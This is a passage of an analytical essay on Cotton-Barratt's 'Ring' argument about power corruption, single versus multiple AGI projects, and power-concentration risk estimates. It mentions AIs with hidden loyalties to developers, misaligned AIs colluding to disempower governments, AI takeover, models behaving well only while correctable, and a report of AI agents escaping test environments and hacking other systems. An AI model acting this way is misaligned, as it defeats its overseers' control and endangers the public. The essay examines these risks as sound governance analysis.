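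This seems to conflict with Bendahan and colleagues' finding that honesty didn't protect leaders. But 168 leaders is a fairly small sample for detecting such an effect, and scoring well for honesty isn't the same as caring about being a moral person. DeCelles and colleagues also studied the feeling of power, whereas Bendahan's leaders had actual power and could make money by abusing it, which is more like running an AI project.

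Some evidence also suggests that power changes people. In another experiment, researchers told 206 people that they had the best leadership score, but made only half of them the boss of a group task. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* attributes the bosses' misuse of their position to a rise in narcissism. An experiment like this can't show that the change would last. In their 2013 research review, *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis write that power can profoundly change people and also frees them to express themselves.

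Power could also stop someone from improving morally without giving them any new vice. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey*, a LessWrong post, argues that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant emotions that life forces on people. A person whom a superintelligent AI obeyed could avoid both, and could even ask the AI for self-actualization with as little hardship as possible. The argument is speculative, but it describes a danger that a short experiment would not detect.

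The disagreement between the two views matters less to the essay than to anyone choosing a project's leaders. Cotton-Barratt starts from mixed motives, so the corruption he describes is already partly a matter of existing desires coming out. If power only reveals character, those choosing leaders could pick good people and worry less. But they would have to judge the candidates before they had power, when they were still under ordinary social pressure and had strong reasons to look good.

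They would also be choosing mostly from people who wanted the job, since those best suited to it might turn it down, as Gandalf did. The experiments don't measure how bad this problem is, because the researchers assigned power at random to exclude it. In the record of rulers, we can't separate this problem from everything else that goes wrong in a dictatorship. The claim that unscrupulous people are more likely to gain power is among the most plausible steps in Cotton-Barratt's argument, but none of these studies tests it.

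### Aligning people and aligning AI

Cotton-Barratt compares this to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Some people ask how we align humans with each other, hoping to learn something useful for AI. He answers that we don't do it very well by the standard we apply to AI. Few of us would give absolute power to any AI that developers can currently build, and we wouldn't readily give it to a human either. He suspects that more than a few people would do terrible things with it. Human society works anyway because many people with roughly similar amounts of power depend on each other and push each other towards the common good.

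Bendahan's second experiment gives this some support, but it also shows that individual virtue makes some difference. Of the 67 high-power leaders who hadn't endorsed selfishness, 13 never chose it in the last ten rounds, although nobody could have punished them. That is too few to make it safe to choose a leader at random, and the sums they resisted were fairly small, since leaders earned about $59 on average.

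Cotton-Barratt's account also allows for both social pressure and virtue. If social pressure improves people's real motives, some of the improvement should outlast the pressure. A decent person who gained absolute power might then stay decent for a while, and how long matters a lot. Of the studies discussed here, only those of rulers follow people for decades, and they measure how economies performed rather than how the rulers' characters changed.

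In a footnote, Cotton-Barratt considers giving the power to an AI that we had reason to believe was robustly aligned, so that it would keep its good values as it grew more powerful. We might hope that such an AI would need less social pressure than a human ruler to stay good. This hope goes back at least to the 1960s. *All Watched Over* takes its title from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem about "machines of loving grace", which inspired Californian computer hobbyists in the 1970s. But Cotton-Barratt doubts that we could be confident of an AI's values, and he has the same doubt about people. Some humans might remain benevolent dictators for a very long time, but it's hard to tell whether any would.

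We can't infer much from evidence about humans about whether power would corrupt an AI, which has no testosterone and might not have mixed motives. In some ways an AI should be easier to assess than a human candidate, because its developers can copy it and test it in thousands of invented situations. But its good behaviour while they can still correct it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't, just as people's generosity in public is weak evidence of their generosity in private.

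## One project or several: strategic analysis, estimates and the conduct of AI companies

If great power is dangerous because it frees people from outside pressure, then several AI projects might preserve some of that pressure. Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons why Three Rings could be safer than one.

One reason is that projects competing for customers have to sell AI at competitive prices, which makes everyone else more capable and so harder to exploit. Customers also gain bargaining power. A government with other suppliers could refuse to buy from a project until it had strong evidence that the AI wasn't secretly loyal to its developers, or that the AI didn't pose unreasonable risks.

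If one project behaved badly, its rivals and the people empowered by their products could also stop dealing with it, and penalise anyone who continued to do so. Cotton-Barratt thinks this might improve the projects' real motives over time, as he believes social pressure does for individuals.

He concedes that the projects might collude, and that three is still a small number. The AI systems might also collude without their owners, in which case rivalry between the owners wouldn't help much. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that developers will probably train their systems in similar ways. If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

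### One project with many licensees

In Cotton-Barratt's licensing example, one project trains the best models, and many companies fine-tune them (adapt them with some further training) and sell the results.

Suppose there are forty licensees. A hospital that dislikes its supplier can turn to thirty-nine others, so prices should be fairly low and the products varied. But all forty companies depend on decisions that only the project can make. It can refuse to renew a licence, give a favoured company the new model two months early, or license an older model and keep the best one for itself. It also controls what goes into the model before anyone else gets it. If somebody at the project trained a secret loyalty into the model, and fine-tuning didn't remove it, switching suppliers wouldn't protect the hospital from it.

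Cotton-Barratt hopes that careful oversight of the process would keep the licensees on an equal footing. That would prevent favouritism, but it would not obviously prevent a model from having a hidden loyalty or a developer from holding a model back from the licensees. He adds in a footnote that a single point of control may make some risks easier to manage, presumably because one party could withdraw a dangerous model everywhere at once.

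His principles of good incentives, checks and balances, and limits on anyone's control over appointments apply to this project as much as to one that sells directly. With good incentives, for example, a researcher who reports a problem would be better off for it, even if nobody outside can reward or punish the project as a whole. Stalin's rise shows why control over appointments matters. As general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, he controlled its appointments, and the people he promoted helped him defeat better-known rivals. Limiting this control may be the most useful of the three principles in practice, since outsiders can check who appoints whom long before a project becomes powerful.

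### Advice for someone who has already won

In *So you've taken over the world*, a post in his newsletter, Cotton-Barratt imagines that none of this worked. The head of an AI project that is weeks ahead of its competitors has crippled their research with cyberattacks, because an AI adviser estimated a 25% chance that everyone would otherwise die. A few months later, the project has enough robots to control the world. Cotton-Barratt says something has gone horribly wrong if this ever happens, and that he can't really imagine plausible circumstances in which he would think it right.

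His most urgent advice is that the ruler should stop being a single point of failure, since a stroke could ruin everything. On the first day, the ruler should choose a council of people they admire, give it a short constitution, and arrange for it to take charge in a month unless they change the plan before then. In the first week, they should reduce violent conflict with as little intervention as possible and press ahead with automated medical research. Within a month, they should guarantee important rights to people and organisations, set up a better interim government and tell the world honestly what has happened. Within a year, they should give everyone access to superhuman AI advice.

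Cotton-Barratt also recommends making some people so secure that the ruler couldn't destroy them even in a rage, because only such people can give honest advice. He would delay long-term commitments where possible, and make them reversible if a large majority later sees a mistake.

The one-month deadline for the council is clever because a leader who always finds it more prudent to keep power a little longer would lose it by doing nothing. But the leader can still amend the plan and has picked every member of the council, which breaks Cotton-Barratt's own rule about appointments. He acknowledges a deeper tension, that giving up power in a rush risks serious mistakes, while each extra day of holding it adds to the harm. It would be much better to settle these arrangements before anybody has won.

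### Should the West have only one project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers both sides of the choice between one project and several, which Cotton-Barratt treated one-sidedly. Tom Davidson did the original thinking for this research note, and Rose Hadshar helped with later thinking, structure and writing. They count development as centralized if only one project does pretraining, the main stage of training a model. Several companies under strict regulation would still count as several projects.

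A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it is unclear how much this would help. Regulation could slow the companies anyway, and they also compete to look responsible, for instance by publishing safety research or scrutinising each other's systems.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's chips would speed up the Western project, and a longer lead would give it more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might pool its chips too, or blockade Taiwan to slow the West down. The Western project might also be bureaucratic and less innovative than competing companies. And if the American government had created it to beat China, pausing could be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead.

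It is also unclear whether centralizing would improve security. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier. It could even be easier to penetrate if it had more staff and buildings than the separate companies combined. Davidson and Hadshar think centralizing is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has the resources and would have the strongest motive.

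They are most confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would control more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would also be closer to the government, partly because the president would have only one project to oversee. Market mechanisms and checks could reduce the danger, but the project could later abandon them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

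Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it's very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power. They also think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. This seems right, but it doesn't much help someone who has to choose before knowing which version they will get.

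Their verdict isn't entirely independent of the Ring essay, since Cotton-Barratt commented on their drafts and had thanked both of them for help with his essay. The verdict also depends on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought the risk was 50% could accept nearly all of their analysis and still want one project.

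Davidson and Hadshar reject the idea that centralization is inevitable. If selling AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both break even. To stop the leader from pulling far ahead, regulators could make it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. Davidson and Hadshar think such measures could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well.

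### More projects, more gambles

A commenter on LessWrong objected that the note had missed an important argument for having fewer projects. The commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. Drawing one misaligned AI could be catastrophic, and drawing an aligned one three months earlier might not help much, because the commenter thinks destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. The commenter concluded that we should draw as few balls as possible and inspect each one carefully.

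The commenter gave the example of a 5% risk of disaster per project. If the risks are independent, three projects have a 14% chance of at least one disaster. The same reasoning applies to theft. The commenter supposed that spies have a 50% chance of stealing from a project if there is only one, or a 33% chance against each of three because they must divide their effort. They would then have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of the three.

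Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that she worried more about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson went further and argued that one good project could save the rest. It might find an alignment method and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AIs to seek power, which would make every developer and regulator more careful. If each project had a 40% chance of solving alignment, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of three independent projects would succeed.

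Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement is about whether a success spreads more easily than a disaster. The commenter doubted that companies would hand valuable secrets to competitors and had seen no race to the top on safety in the previous year. Davidson thought that one good project would far outweigh one bad one at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world. That is a big concession, because the Ring essay is mainly about that later stage. It is also doubtful that projects would fail independently, since companies copy each other's methods and so will probably share many failures.

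Some invented numbers illustrate how the danger of an AI takeover trades off against the danger of people permanently seizing power, assuming that the two can't both happen.

| Invented figures | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 7% |
| Permanent seizure of power by people | 5% | 9% |
| Either disaster | 15% | 16% |

If both disasters are equally bad, several projects are slightly better than one. But many people would think it worse for a misaligned AI to kill everyone than for a dictator to rule forever, and in this example one project is better if a permanent dictatorship is less than three quarters as bad as an AI takeover. Even if the two are equally bad, one project is better if it cuts the takeover risk to 5% instead of 7%, since its total risk then falls to 14%. Nobody can estimate these risks to within two percentage points, which is a good reason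 to share Davidson and Hadshar's uncertainty.

### Who would take control?

A more recent estimate covers only the human danger. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The post appeared on LessWrong on 26 November 2026 and links to Forethought's newsletter. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around it are wide.

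The 23% figure leaves out worlds where alignment fails, so we can't compare it directly with an overall estimate of the risk of AI takeover. If there were a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, for example, this danger would add about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk. That would still be very high. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

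Most of the estimated risk involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders come to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

If these proportions are roughly right, they weaken Aschenbrenner's case in "Situational Awareness" for trusting a government project more than a chief executive. A national project would put the head of government and the best AI in the same organisation, making the partnership that worries nonplus much easier. But having several Western companies instead would do little about the risk of an autocracy overtaking the democracies, and might increase that risk if it slowed the West down.

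Cotra gives a reason to think 8% could be too low. If takeoff is fast, a company might keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten even the American military. Or it might sell the AI to the government and the army, which would then depend on systems that could be loyal to the company's chief executive. Either way, the government might lose the means to stop the company. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalization was much more likely, which fits nonplus's estimate better. The disagreement is probably about how quickly officials would notice what was happening and act on it.

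### The companies in 2026

In June 2026 at least three companies were building AI that could become the One Ring of Cotton-Barratt's analogy. Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years, and that their chatbots were fairly interchangeable. The argument from trade depends on this kind of parity, but she doubts it will last once AI does most AI research. If research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. The other companies would still be only three months behind, but they might no longer be able to restrain the leader.

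It would be difficult to keep the companies evenly matched, and trying to do so would leave each of them less time for safety. Cotra therefore favours two other rules, with a third party to verify compliance. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise.

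Anthropic has recently moved away from the first of these rules. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Dario Amodei (November 2026) announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If Anthropic trains a better model during the pause, its own staff could have abilities that the public can't buy. This weakens the trade mechanism, which works only if the projects sell their strongest systems. Anthropic has a serious reason for the pause, since criminals could also buy a powerful model that is sold to everybody. But every leading company has the same reason to hold models back, and it gets stronger as the models improve.

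Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This limits the company's private advantage a little, though two weeks is short compared with an open-ended pause. He had delayed the start of pretraining for the next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which is some evidence that companies with close rivals can still slow down.

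The number of companies may also be a poor guide to how many people share power. The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut argues that automation shrinks the group in control inside each company. A chief executive today needs thousands of employees, who can object, leak documents or resign. If AI systems did their work, a handful of people might be enough to run the company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders could also have an AI workforce loyal only to them. Three companies run by five people each would then be a much weaker check on power than three companies with thousands of staff. Cotton-Barratt's principles for institutions are therefore important even in a world of Three Rings.

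Outside sanctions on AI companies vary in strength. The companies made a White House commitment in September 2026 that was only "morally binding", so breaking it presumably carries no legal penalty. The European Union has stronger powers, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

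A planned investigation could lead to punishment, which a moral commitment does not threaten. Because the pressure comes from a public authority rather than a rival company, it gives little support to the idea that rival AI projects would keep each other in check. It does suggest that outsiders can hold AI companies to account while the companies still need access to the outsiders' markets. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might not need that access.

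### The essay's influence

Cotton-Barratt now thinks the mood he wanted to change has become healthier. In a later comment on the essay, he wrote that he mostly wouldn't link to it any more and would prefer more substantive research, though he might still use it to convey the mood. As a sign of this change, he mentioned Hadshar's article on extreme power concentration, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in April 2025 and updated that December. He wasn't sure whether his essay had led to any of the new research.

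Davidson replied that the essay probably hadn't caused the report on AI-enabled coups. He had already been thinking about the risks of centralizing AGI development, and he believed his co-author Lukas Finnveden had already been thinking about coups. But he said the essay had influenced his thinking and made him more confident about disagreeing with the prevailing view.
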